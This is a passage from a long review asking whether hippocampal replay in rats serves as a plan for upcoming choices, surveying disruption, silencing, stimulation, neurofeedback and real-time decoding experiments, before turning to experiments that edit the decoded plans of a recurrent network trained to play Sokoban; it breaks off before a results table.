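Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from rats in a large open arena. The rats alternated between searching for food at a random location, which kept changing, and returning for more to a location called Home. Home stayed the same throughout a session but moved every day. Before a rat set off for Home, its hippocampus produced brief sequences of place cell activity that tended to begin at the rat's current location and end at Home. On most return trips, the rat had not travelled between that start and that goal before, so these sequences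 are hard to explain as copies of earlier journeys.

Other recordings link replay to the coming choice. The 2018 review *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes an experiment in a two-choice maze. Once the rats were choosing correctly more than 85% of the time, forward replay just before a choice was more likely to trace the correct path than the wrong one. Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, found that replay just before a rat set off for a reward, or just after it arrived, favoured the path of the current journey. The occurrence of this replay predicted how accurately the rat chose afterwards. The bias towards the current path disappeared during long pauses. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) reported that hippocampal sequences in the three seconds before departure differed depending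 on where the rat was about to go.

Replay may also relate to a choice further ahead. In another recent experiment, rats had to use information across several actions separated in time. Their replay of distant parts of the maze matched choices they made only after completing a different subtask. An analysis that compared each replay with the next turn would have missed this relationship. The match appeared only when the replayed information could reduce how much the rats had to remember, which suggests that they were doing more than replaying familiar places automatically. But the match is still a correlation, and the replay might have accompanied a plan held somewhere else.

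A problem with the open-arena result is that Home was both where the rat was about to go and where it had most often found food that day. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) designed a task to separate the two.

In each trial, the rat started at a home port, held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds, and then chose one of eight arms. Only one arm gave a large reward, and after it had done so 4 to 15 times, the large reward moved to a different arm without any signal. The rats therefore alternated between searching for the rewarded arm and returning to it, and the enforced pause before each choice gave them time to replay paths.

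Gillespie and colleagues recorded from four trained rats in an eight-arm maze. Between 35% and 47% of ripples, depending on the rat, represented a part of the maze where the rat was not. While the rats were searching for the newly rewarded arm, about 20% of these remote replays before a choice represented the arm rewarded in the previous block of trials, compared with the 12.5% expected if they were spread evenly over the arms. This was true even when the rat had not just visited that arm and was not about to. The arm the rat was about to choose was over-represented in two of the four rats, and only slightly. The pattern was much the same once the rats had found the new arm and were returning to it reliably.

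Comparing individual trials gave no better support for planning. On average, the rats replayed the arm they were about to choose less than once per trial, and on many trials they chose an arm without replaying it. Two rats replayed the upcoming arm about equally often before correct choices and before errors, and the other two replayed it more before errors. A statistical model given the number of replays of each relevant arm was at or near chance at telling correct trials from errors. Gillespie and colleagues also tested whether replay discouraged rats from visiting the replayed arm. It did not seem to, since replay of the previously rewarded arm was no less likely to precede a visit to that arm than a visit to any other. Restricting the analysis to the last replay before each choice made no difference.

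Reward history did affect replay. The rats replayed the current rewarded arm more as they collected rewards there, and the increase was consistent across rats only after about five rewards. After the reward moved, they kept replaying the old arm for at least two more blocks, although they stopped favouring it in their choices within a few trials. They also replayed arms they had not visited recently more than arms they had just left. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to preserve memories of places that have been valuable or that the animal might otherwise forget. On this view, rats in the open arena replayed paths to Home because they had so often found food there, and would have done so wherever they were going next.

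This is a good explanation of why the open-arena sequences ended at Home. It seems to fit less well with the experiment with the intervening subtask, where the match between replay and later choices depended on memory demands.

Replay could also guide a rat's choice without predicting it. A rat might replay both arms of a maze before every choice, compare them and pick the better one. Its replay would be the same whichever arm it chose, but without replay it would have to guess. The results from the eight-arm maze fit this simple account poorly, because the chosen arm often did not appear in replay at all. A more complicated account is possible if another brain area picks out the few relevant replays and ignores the rest. Gillespie and colleagues know of no evidence for such filtering, but they do not rule it out.

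### Disrupting ripples in rats that already know the rules

Deceuninck and Kloosterman tested the shorter time scales directly by beginning to disrupt ripples only after their rats had learned the rules of a task. The correct places still changed every trial or day, so the rats had to keep learning and remembering new ones. If ripples support the next choice or memory over minutes, disrupting them should make performance drop immediately.

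Five rats performed each of three tasks. The first two used a maze with eight arms.

In the first task, the experimenters opened four randomly chosen arms one at a time, and the rat collected food from each. After a short delay, all eight arms opened and the rat had to go to the four it had not yet visited. A trial lasted about a minute and ended at the first mistake. Each session mixed disrupted trials, trials with delayed stimulation and trials without stimulation.

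In the second task, food was available in the same four arms for a whole day, and the rat had 25 trials to learn which four. Here and in the third task, the stimulation condition stayed the same for a whole session, and disruption continued during the breaks.

Deceuninck and Kloosterman added the third task because the first two, unlike the W-track, do not require rats to remember the order of their visits. They used four arms of a twelve-arm maze and rewarded the rat only for visiting them in a particular order, which it had to discover anew each day.

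| Task and measure | Ripples disrupted | Delayed stimulation | No stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the remaining arms: share of trials without an error | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Return to the day's four arms: share of the last ten trials without an error | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Return to the day's four arms: first trial after three correct ones in a row | 10.8 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Follow the day's order: share of late visits that were correct | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
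| Follow the day's order: share of late runs of five visits that were all correct | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

None of these measures differed significantly between conditions. The disrupted rats also did not run more slowly or take longer over each visit, which might have suggested they were less sure where to go. In the first task, the rats' most common error was returning to the arms they had visited earliest, which is consistent with fading memory. Disrupting ripples did not change that pattern.

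Deceuninck and Kloosterman conclude that waking ripples do not support the coming choice or memory over minutes, and that their effect probably accumulates over more than an hour. The data are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the planning hypothesis. If rats normally depended on a complete replay to choose an arm, cutting ripples short throughout the trial should have caused far more errors than it did.

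The results of the first task do not rule out a modest effect. The task had roughly 150 trials in each condition. If we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between disrupted and delayed-stimulation trials runs from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 5. That range includes both the eight-point drop that Jadhav and colleagues found in trained rats and no drop at all.

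The disruption may also have come too late. The equipment detected ripples a median of 37 milliseconds after they began. About a quarter of the ripples lasted more than 100 milliseconds, and these were a third over when detected. The shorter ones were 58% over. If the start of a replay is enough to indicate a destination, many of the rats' plans may have survived. Deceuninck and Kloosterman reply that long ripples seem to matter most for memory and that their pulses removed nearly 70% of each. They also point out that when their laboratory had used the same method, with similar delays, to disrupt ripples after learning, it impaired rats' memory for highly rewarded places.

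None of the three tasks showed a deficit, and there was no positive control, a task in which the same disruption is known to cause one. That earlier experiment partly makes up for this by showing that the equipment can affect behaviour. But it involved ripples after learning, and a partly preserved ripple might be enough for an immediate choice but not to consolidate a memory. Running another group of rats on the W-track with the same detector would have been a better check.

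A third possibility is that the rats did not need the hippocampus by the time the disruption began. Earlier experiments had shown that the first two tasks depend on it, and that the first still does after continued training. The third task was new, and Deceuninck and Kloosterman inferred that it depends on the hippocampus from its similarity to other tasks. They acknowledge that long practice may have led the rats to a less demanding strategy that relies mainly on other brain areas.

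If their conclusion is right, they still have to explain why disrupting ripples slows learning on the W-track. They offer three suggestions.

The first is that rats on the W-track start out knowing neither the maze nor the rule. Ripples could help them learn both over days by stabilising the hippocampal map or linking experiences from different trials. This would matter most for outbound trips, where the correct path is ambiguous.

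The second is that rats eventually solve the W-track by learning a fixed pattern of turns (left, left, right, right). This kind of habit depends on the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain. Ripples might help rats shift from using a map to using the habit. If so, disrupting ripples would delay the shift without affecting any particular choice.

The third suggestion is that ripples support memory of the last few moments, but only while a task is unfamiliar, and that the cortex takes over later. Deceuninck and Kloosterman propose testing this by disrupting ripples on selected W-track trials.

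If any of the three suggestions is right, disruption should have little effect on a rat that has thoroughly mastered the W-track. The eight-point drop in trained rats is weak evidence against all three.

### Silencing the hippocampus before departure

Silencing the hippocampus altogether is a blunter way to test whether a rat needs a replayed path. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (Duszkiewicz, Rossato and colleagues, 2023) tried this in the task that Pfeiffer and Foster had used. After eight training sessions, the researchers infused muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into a large part of the hippocampus 40 minutes before a session. The infusion had only minimal effects on how the rats navigated.

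The drug was clearly working, because the same dose stopped hippocampal cells from firing in anaesthetised rats and severely impaired memory in a pool where rats had to find a hidden platform that moved every day. So some of the best-known plan-like sequences come from a task that rats can perform with most of the hippocampus silenced. Duszkiewicz and colleagues raise the possibility that another area works out the route and the hippocampus merely receives the result. Alternatively, the rats may normally use the hippocampal sequences but be able to get Home another way, such as by tracking their own movements.

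The two kinds of navigation can be separated. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) trained rats in an arena with six sand-filled wells. Each day, the rats could reach food in only one well. Each rat learned which one, and 90 minutes later it had to find that well again from a start box at the edge of the arena.

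Some rats started trials from different sides of the arena, so they had to know where the well was in relation to the room (allocentric, or map-based, navigation). Others started from the same side throughout a session and could learn a course relative to their own bodies (egocentric navigation). When Gobbo and colleagues drew curtains around the arena and removed the landmarks inside it, the first group's performance fell to chance, while the second group did as well as before. This is strong evidence that the two groups were navigating differently.

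Gobbo and colleagues then imaged CA1 in the ten seconds before the rats left the start box. They found activity in cells whose preferred locations were at the wells, up to 1.5 metres away. Cells with preferred locations at the correct well made up a larger share of this activity before correct trials than before incorrect ones. On the first trial of the day, when the rats could not yet know where the food was, the activity still over-represented the well they would visit first, particularly in the map-based group.

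To test whether the rats needed this activity, Gobbo and colleagues gave a new set of animals JAWS, a protein that silences neurons under red light. They switched the light on when a rat entered the start box and off when it left. They scored performance as

1 − k/5,

where k is the number of wrong wells in which the rat dug before reaching the right one. A rat that guesses makes 2.5 errors on average and scores 0.5. Trained rats in the imaging experiment had usually scored between 0.85 and 0.95.

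The nine map-based rats with JAWS made significantly more errors with the light on than with it off (p < 0.001), although they still performed above chance. Light made no significant difference to the eight body-centred rats with JAWS (p = 0.99), or to control rats that had only a fluorescent protein in their neurons, whether map-based (five rats, p = 0.62) or body-centred (six rats, p = 0.99). Keeping the light on for the whole trial impaired the map-based rats slightly more, but not significantly so (p = 0.12).

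This is better evidence for an effect on the next choice than any W-track result. The rats had learned the day's location 90 minutes earlier with the hippocampus working normally, and in the start-box sessions it could work again once they entered the arena. Slower learning therefore can't explain the errors.

But besides the decoded destination, the light also suppressed activity representing the rat's current location and any memory of the day's well that CA1 was helping to retrieve. A rat that had forgotten which well contained food would dig in the wrong places, just like one that remembered the well but could not plan a route to it. In separate recordings from five rats, the light also reduced ripples. The imaging method tracks calcium inside cells, which changes too slowly to reveal the order of firing within a tenth of a second. Gobbo and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the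 cells were active in replay, in theta sequences or in some other pattern, and they caution against applying their results to replay.

In the body-centred rats, CA1 activity in the start box also represented wells, though less precisely, and silencing it did not measurably harm their performance. Evidently, a destination can be decoded from CA1 before the rat leaves even if the rat does not need CA1 to get there.

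Gobbo and colleagues suggest that rats on the W-track may use a map for outbound trips, which would explain why those trips are the vulnerable ones. The same reasoning might explain how rats could reach Home under muscimol, if they did so by tracking their own movements. It explains less well why Deceuninck and Kloosterman's rats performed normally when ripples were disrupted, since earlier work indicates that their first two tasks depend on the hippocampus. If these rats were still relying on the hippocampus, some activity outside ripples was probably guiding them.

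### Theta sequences as another candidate

Deceuninck and Kloosterman propose that theta sequences guide the rat's next choice. These sequences occur mostly while the rat is moving, when ripple detectors are inactive or detect few ripples to disrupt.

Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, disturbed theta sequences while apparently leaving replay intact. They used light to activate a group of inhibitory neurons in the medial septum, an area that helps set the hippocampal theta rhythm. They did this at a particular phase of each theta cycle, and only while the rat was running. The theta rhythm became weaker, and place cells no longer fired in their usual precise order. Individual cells still preferred the same locations, so the rats kept a normal map but lost much of the regular forward sweep across it.

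Four rats received this treatment while learning the W-track for the first time. The light was active during the first and last thirds of each period on the track, which covered about two thirds of trials. The treated rats performed much worse than eight control rats on outbound trips (p = 0.01), but the difference on inbound trips was not significant (p = 0.126). Control rats strongly avoided going back to the side arm they had just visited, while treated rats returned to it about as often as expected by chance.

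Disrupting ripples causes this same selective deficit. Yet Joshi and colleagues found no consistent change in the rate or length of ripples, and replay still traced continuous paths at normal speeds. With so few animals, they could have missed a subtle change, but they saw no loss like the one closed-loop disruption causes. So replay that appeared normal was not enough for the rats to learn the outbound rule.

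It is less clear when the rats needed the theta sequences. The light was off during the middle third of each period, but the rats did not recover and their sequences remained disturbed. Joshi and colleagues suggest that losing the sequences early interferes with rapid changes in the connections between neurons, with lasting effects on learning. A reviewer of the paper noted that theta power on the W-track did not fully return while the light was off, so the stimulation may have had a lingering effect. The same reviewer had earlier suggested that the rats might have been unable to remember their last visit, rather than to learn the rule. The medial septum also sends signals to many areas besides the hippocampus, and disturbing those signals could have contributed to the deficit.

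Recordings suggest that theta sequences may be more closely tied to current goals than replay is. The preprint *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations* reports that theta sequences in rats standing still preferentially represented the rat's next choice in a memory task. Ripples were rare and tended to represent places the rat visited often. That bias resembles the one Gillespie and colleagues found.

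*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from five rats on a maze of separate platforms. At each step, a rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring ones rose, then moved to one of them. Usually neither platform lay directly towards the goal, so Yu and colleagues could distinguish the direction of the goal from the directions in which the rat was facing and moving. The theta sequences pointed mainly towards the goal. In the last five seconds of waiting, they pointed towards it more strongly before correct choices than before incorrect ones, even after accounting for the rat's distance from the goal.

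The rats did not yet know which two platforms would be available, so they could not have been planning the exact next step. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the direction of a sequence and the direction the rat then moved. The sequences seem to have represented where the rat ultimately wanted to go. To use them, the rat would have had to combine that goal with the options in front of it. We don't know whether it did, because the sequences are only known to correlate with correct choices.

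## Can an experiment change what is replayed, rather than whether a ripple occurs?

If a rat uses a replayed path as a plan, then replacing a replay of the left arm with one of the right arm in an otherwise intact ripple should make the rat turn right instead of left. Researchers can make this kind of change in an artificial network by steering it, but making it in a living brain is much harder.

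Explaining why a rat replays a certain path would not settle whether the path guides its choice. The model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* explains existing findings about replay using principles of memory, without assuming that replay improves behaviour. According to the paper, though, other brain systems could sometimes read out such a replay and use it to make a decision.

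### Decoding a replay before it ends

To interrupt the replay of one path and spare another, the equipment has to identify the path before the ripple ends. Researchers usually decode replay after the recording. They first sort the spikes, using each one's shape to assign it to a neuron and discarding those they cannot assign, but real-time systems skip this step.

Chu, Coulter and colleagues (2025), in *RealtimeDecoder*, describe one such system. While the rat explores, the software stores the size of each spike on the four wires of an electrode, along with the rat's position at that moment. Later, it compares each new spike with the stored ones. If a is the difference in size between a new spike and a stored one, the stored spike gets a weight proportional to

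exp(−a² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how similar two spikes must be to count as alike. Adding up the weights at each position shows where the rat used to be when such spikes occurred. The software corrects for how long the rat spent at each position and combines the evidence from all the electrodes. Silence also counts as evidence, because an electrode that is usually busy at some position makes that position less likely when it is quiet. The estimate is updated every 6 milliseconds.

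Each update takes about 2 milliseconds to compute, and most of the delay is deliberate. The software has to wait for recent spikes to be processed, and it averages several estimates so that a stray burst of spikes does not trigger a response. Averaging over a longer period would reduce false alarms but add to the delay. In a pilot experiment with one rat, Chu and colleagues allowed up to 36 milliseconds for spikes to be processed and averaged the estimates over 36 milliseconds. With these settings, the response would come roughly 45 to 75 milliseconds after a clear representation began. That delay is short enough for rewarding a rat with milk, but many ripples would be nearly over by then.

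The system in *Real-time classification of experience-related ensemble spiking patterns for closed-loop applications* identified replay with an average delay of 50 milliseconds. It detected bursts containing replay with sensitivity and specificity above 70%, and classified their content correctly more than 95% of the time. Suppose an experimenter used a system with these minimum figures to block 100-millisecond replays of the left arm. It would respond correctly to about two thirds of them (0.70 × 0.95) and interrupt each one halfway through, removing only about a third of the left-arm replay. If the rat replayed the left arm twice before choosing, the system would have about a 44% chance of interrupting both replays, assuming the misses were independent.

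The decoder will also misclassify some right-arm replays as left-arm ones and cut them short. Both kinds of error reduce the difference between the blocked and spared paths, so they are more likely to hide a real effect than to produce a false one.

Two paths that share a beginning pose another problem, which faster computers would not solve. A replay that starts from a rat's position in the centre arm of the W-track covers the same ground at first, whichever side arm it ends in. The decoder cannot identify the side arm until the replay passes the junction, and by then other brain areas may have received the same information. Two separate environments are easier to tell apart, because different sets of cells can distinguish them from the start.

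### Blocking the replay of one environment

Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues (2020) used this in *Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit*. Gridchyn's doctoral thesis (2018), *Reactivation content is important for consolidation of spatial memory*, describes the experiment in detail.

Four rats learned where to find food on two round boards, each 120 centimetres across and covered in small holes. Each board had food in one hole, a different one each day, and the rats usually learned its location in two or three trials. They then rested for four hours. Each day, Gridchyn disrupted replay of one randomly chosen board, the target, and used the other as the control.

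During the rest, a computer detected moments when many hippocampal cells fired within 20 milliseconds of one another. It then compared the most likely position on the target board with the most likely position on the control board. Unless an event was among the 20% that most clearly represented the control board, the computer switched on a light for 100 milliseconds to disrupt the firing of neurons that carried a light-sensitive protein. If the rats replayed both boards equally often, at most about 40% of the control board's events and almost none of the target board's were left undisturbed.

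This intervention was much faster than the systems described above. The electrical signal in the hippocampus changed about one millisecond after the spike that triggered the light, although the 20-millisecond count first took some time to build up. The computer only had to choose between two boards and had done much of the calculation in advance. Synchronous firing also tends to begin before the ripple, so Gridchyn's detector responded 17 milliseconds earlier, on average, than a standard ripple detector would have.

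After the rest, the rats searched each board for three minutes with no food present. On 18 of the 21 test days, they spent more of that time near the correct hole on the control board than on the target board. On 15 days, they also passed near the correct hole more often on the control board, and on two days the counts were tied. When the food returned, their first route to it was more direct on the control board on 16 days. All three differences remained significant when Gridchyn left out any one of the four rats.

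This is good evidence that the content of hippocampal activity during rest matters for later memory. The same rat learned both locations and slept through the same light pulses between learning and testing, so poor sleep, discomfort or a general shortage of ripples should have harmed its memory of both boards. The result supports necessity, in the sense used for plans, because the rats remembered a location less well after losing activity that represented its environment.

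How the light harmed the memory is less clear. The protein also entered inhibitory neurons, and silencing those released other cells from inhibition. The light reduced firing by at least a quarter in 457 cells but at least doubled it in 732, so it replaced the replay more with disordered firing than with silence. Making the wrong cells fire together just as the target board's cells became active might have damaged the memory directly. Gridchyn thinks this extra firing is unlikely to have changed connections in a way that affected memory. Delivering the same light just after target events would test this possibility directly.

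The detector caught 93% of ripples, but only 36% of the events it detected met the criterion for a ripple, so many of the disrupted events were not ripples in the usual sense. The experiment therefore tested the content of synchronous firing in general, not just during ripples.

When the rats returned to the target board, their place cells fired in less familiar patterns than on the control board. After more rewarded trials, the original map came back. In IST Austria's *The librarian of memory* (2020), group leader Jozsef Csicsvari concludes that the memory had survived but the rats could not retrieve it. This is plausible, although learning the same location on the same board again might have produced a similar map even if the memory had been lost.

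Either way, the experiment did not test whether the rats used a plan for their next choice, because it removed events that represented a whole environment, up to several hours before the rats searched it. It also did not change the path within an event. The rats might have needed replay of the target board to keep or retrieve a memory of it, and then worked out their route to the food in some other way.

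### Activating cells for a chosen place

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, tested instead whether activating the representation of a single location is sufficient to drive behaviour. Mice, held in place by the head, ran along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait in a reward zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. More than ten licks outside the zone ended the trial, as did running into the end wall.

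Robinson and colleagues used a microscope to record about 600 CA1 neurons at a time and worked out which were place cells. They then used light to activate chosen cells. In some sessions, these were cells that normally fired in the reward zone. In others, they were cells that fired near the start of the track or cells with no preferred location. On each trial, the light came on for one second as the mouse passed a point in the middle of the track, before the reward zone.

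Activating the reward-zone cells made the mice lick more at that point (p = 0.0098, 12 sessions in eight mice), although only about 15 cells responded on average. Activating start-zone cells did not increase licking, and neither did activating a larger number of cells with no preferred location, so the extra licking probably did not come from a general increase in hippocampal activity. The mice ran past the reward zone more often when the light activated start-zone cells than when it activated reward-zone cells.

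This is direct evidence of sufficiency for a representation of the mouse's current location, not of where it intends to go. A mouse whose reward-zone cells were active behaved as if it had already reached the zone. If the activity had worked as a plan, the mouse should have kept running towards the reward zone and licked only once it got there.

The cells may also have represented more than location. Reward-zone cells normally fire while a mouse is slowing down and licking, so activating them might have evoked an expectation of reward or a habit of licking. Start-zone cells normally fire while the mouse is running fast and licking little, so the overshooting after their stimulation is ambiguous in the same way, although it is consistent with the mouse mistaking its location.

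The stimulation also had lasting effects. After ten minutes of trials with place-cell stimulation, the preferred locations of many cells had shifted towards the middle of the track, including those of cells that had not responded to the light. Mice that received reward-zone stimulation began to slow down before they reached the point where the light came on, and after the stimulation trials they licked less in the real reward zone. An experiment that repeatedly installs a plan could have the same problem, because later trials may reflect what the animal has learned from the stimulation as well as the stimulation's immediate effect.

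Robinson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that stimulated a reward pathway in an animal's brain each time a chosen place cell fired during sleep. After waking, the animal was more likely to visit the place where that cell normally fired. This suggests that place cells still represent the same places during sleep. But the stimulation made a place more attractive without changing which path the hippocampus represented, and it may have rewarded activity in many other neurons firing at the same time.

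### Rewarding rats for what their hippocampus does

Neurofeedback is a gentler way to change hippocampal activity. The experimenter rewards an animal whenever a chosen pattern appears, and the animal may learn to produce it more often. Loren Frank's laboratory has tried this with ripples and with representations of a particular place.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, used the eight-arm task in which their laboratory had earlier found little relation between replay and the next choice. Four rats learned to hold their nose in a central port until they produced a sufficiently large ripple, which earned them a tone and food. On other trials, they waited about as long at a different port, with no ripple required. After either kind of wait, they chose an arm. The researchers compared these rats with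 the four from the earlier study, which had received no neurofeedback training.

Before the reward, the trained rats produced about twice as many ripples per second on neurofeedback trials as on ordinary waiting trials. The ripples did not become consistently larger. Replay of distant parts of the maze became more frequent, but the mix of arms replayed stayed much the same, including the bias towards previously rewarded arms. After eating, the trained rats stayed at the port only about half as long as the untrained rats. Over the whole time at the port, the two groups produced similar numbers of ripples.

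More ripples before a choice did not improve it. The trained rats were no better on neurofeedback trials than on waiting trials at avoiding arms they had already searched or at returning to the rewarded arm. This counts only weakly against planning, because a single replay of the correct arm may be enough to guide a choice, and the training did not make the rats replay that arm in particular. The experiment shows that rats can control their ripple rate, but it does not test whether replaying any particular path is necessary or sufficient for a choice.

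Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, rewarded rats for the content of their hippocampal activity. Six rats first explored a maze with two arms while a real-time decoder learned which activity went with which position. The rats then had to stay near a port in the centre, from which they could not see the ends of the arms. They earned milk when their hippocampus represented the last 25 centimetres of one arm. To count, the decoded probability, averaged over 30 milliseconds, had to be more than 40% for that area and less than 20% each for the central box and the end of the other arm. The researchers switched the target arm every three days.

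For comparison, the rats had spent the previous four days earning milk at the same port by turning their heads in a particular direction. Their hippocampal activity represented the end of the target arm about twice as often during neurofeedback as it had on those days, and the increase was significant in five of the six rats. It did not represent the base of the same arm more often, so the training had not simply made the rats represent distant places more. Over the weeks, the activity also came to represent the end of the other arm more often, perhaps because that had been the target on other days.

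Only 1% to 4% of these representations ran along the length of the arm, as a replayed path would. Between 65% and 75% covered only the end of the arm or jumped there from the rat's current location. Only 6% to 11% occurred during ripples, and those did not increase consistently with training. Coulter and colleagues suggest that animals may have less control over what their hippocampus represents during ripples, which would make it hard to use neurofeedback to change replay in the strict sense.

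The rats did not have to go to the place they represented, and the experiment had no memory test, so it shows only that rats can control the representation. Adding a choice of arm after each rewarded representation would be informative, but it would not fully settle whether the representation guides the choice. Neurofeedback gives the rat a reason to change its own hippocampal activity. Suppose the rat learns to earn milk by thinking about the left arm, and this thought depends on activity in the prefrontal cortex. That activity might make the rat turn left even if nothing uses the hippocampal representation. In the earlier notation, the experimenter would have changed a cause of Z without setting Z independently of that cause's other effects.

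In an earlier experiment, which Coulter and colleagues discuss, a computer decoded a location from a rat's hippocampal activity and updated a virtual world to match. The rats learned to produce continuous paths to a goal this way. The decoded path affected what happened next, but only because the experimenters had connected the decoder to the virtual world.

### Blocking or installing a single path

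A search of PubMed and the web up to late 2026 found no experiment that blocked or installed one decoded path just before an animal made a choice. The idea of selective blocking is well established, and a project listed on the research grant website Grantome proposes interrupting replay according to its content instead of interrupting all ripples. But Bhattarai and Dragoi's September 2026 study still disrupted ripples regardless of content.

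The W-track would be a good place to try selective blocking. After a trip to the left arm, a replay of that arm would represent where the rat has been, and a replay of the right arm where it should go next. An experimenter could block left-arm replays on some trials and right-arm replays on others, using the same number of pulses for each.

- If ripples help regardless of their content, both treatments should cause the same number of errors.
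- If the rat uses replay to remember its last trip, blocking the left arm should do more harm.
- If the rat uses replay as a plan for its next trip, blocking the right arm should do more harm.

The experiment would need a task that rats cannot easily do without the hippocampus. Duszkiewicz and colleagues found that rats could return to a remembered goal with much of the hippocampus silenced, so blocking replay of a single path in that task could have little effect even if the rats normally used that replay.

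Such an experiment would also need many trials. Jadhav and colleagues found an eight-point drop in trained rats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that size at the 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 440 trips in each condition, even if every trip were independent. If imperfect decoding meant the experimenter could remove only a third of the relevant replay, and the effect shrank in proportion, each condition would need about 3,700 trips.

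Making the brain replay a chosen path would be even harder. Robinson and colleagues activated their cells in five groups for 100 milliseconds each, so activating all of them took half a second, several times as long as a typical ripple. They also grouped the cells by their position in the brain rather than by the order in which the mouse would pass the cells' preferred locations, so the sequence did not trace a path.

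## What happens when the decoded plan of a game-playing network is changed?

In an artificial network, a researcher can replace one decoded route with another using only a few lines of code. The code rewrites the part of the network's memory that holds the route, and the researcher then lets the program continue and sees where it goes. The most detailed tests of this kind use Sokoban.

Each Sokoban level has walls, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it but can't pull it, so a box in a corner stays there and one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

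Bush and colleagues studied a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It is recurrent, meaning it carries memory from one move to the next. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass through a layer updates the numbers that represent a square using the three-by-three block around it, so information spreads across the board step by step. The network learned from reward alone, over 250 million moves.

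The probes decode the box directions described earlier and the direction from which the player (the "agent" in these papers) will next step onto each square. Both features can also take the value "never".

### Sending the player the long way round

Let g be the network's activity at a square and w_k the probe's weights for answer k, which give that answer a score of w_k · g. To push the network towards representing answer k, Bush and colleagues added the weights to the activity:

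g′ = g + w_k.

This raises the score by the squared length of w_k, because w_k · (g + w_k) = w_k · g + |w_k|².

The experiment used two types of level, with 200 levels of each type made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. In the first type, the player can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the second, three boxes start next to targets, and the player can push the fourth to its target by a short route or a long one. When its plan is not changed, the network takes the short option.

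At every step, Bush and colleagues added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for a direction to the first square of the long route, until the player had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with vectors of similar length from untrained, randomly initialised probes. The table gives the average percentage of successes over five probes, with the standard deviation in brackets.

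| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (0.5) | 33.7 (32.7) | 56.2 (1.4) | 31.5 (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 (1.9) | 29.8 (36.8) | 72.7 (1.1) | 30.9 (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8 (0.0) | 27.8 (37.9) | 80.6 (2.4) | 4.1 (5.4) |

The trained probes did much better on average, and all five gave nearly the same result. But the random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. They averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five must have sent the player the long way on more than two thirds of the levels.

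A likely explanation is that almost any large disturbance on the short path can keep the network from routing the player along it, leaving only the long path. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" marks and added only the direction, success fell for both types of level, but much more for the player's routes than for the boxes' routes. They suggest that the network finds the player's path largely by avoiding certain squares. The result for box routes in layer 3 is therefore better evidence that content matters than the highest success rates in the table, because there the trained vectors succeeded on 80.6% of levels and the random ones on 4.1%.

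Changing a whole route is also stronger evidence that the network uses a plan than changing one move. Many features in a network are linked to moving left, including some just before the output that represent only the next move. Adding activity to one of these would make the player go left once, whether or not the network had a plan. Changing a plan should also affect later moves elsewhere on the board. In these experiments, the player had to make a series of correct moves over unedited squares of the long route and then finish the level.

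Bush and colleagues also decoded the plan four steps after the start. In their examples, the arrows now ran along the whole long route. This is unsurprising on the edited squares, since the same probe supplied the vectors and was used to decode the result. But the network itself had filled in the rest of the route, building a different plan around the few entries the experimenters had changed.

In another experiment, the edits improved the network's play. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The network did this every time, unless the experimenters made it wait a few steps before its first move. During the wait, the decoded plan grew backwards from the far end of the corridor to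 the entrance, and the network then pushed the first box out of the way instead.

Bush and colleagues tested whether an edit could replace the waiting time. They marked the corridor entrance as a square the player would step onto, or marked the first box for a push to the side. Either edit could make the network solve levels it otherwise failed, but the effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, the player mark worked very well and the box mark did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box mark worked much better than the player mark. General damage could easily cause a detour, but it is much less likely to produce a solution that normally takes extra computation.

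### Changing single moves on hard levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter test on a DRC network they had trained. They used standard levels from the hardest available set, where a greedy player fails, and scored individual moves.

Their edit was also more exact. If h is the activity and p is the probe's weights for the desired direction, they changed h to

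h′ = h + (p / |p|²) · max(0, α − h · p).

The new score, h′ · p, is α if the old score was lower than α, and is otherwise unchanged. They also set the scores of the other answers to zero. They made these changes only at the square where the player or the box stood, then checked whether the next move went in the chosen direction.

The network often did not make a requested push that would have made the level unsolvable, such as by trapping a box against a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also calculated a best-case figure, which counts a success if the edit worked for any of the three alternative directions. The table compares these results with how well each probe predicted behaviour, measured by its F1 score. This score combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of actual events it detects, and 100 is perfect.

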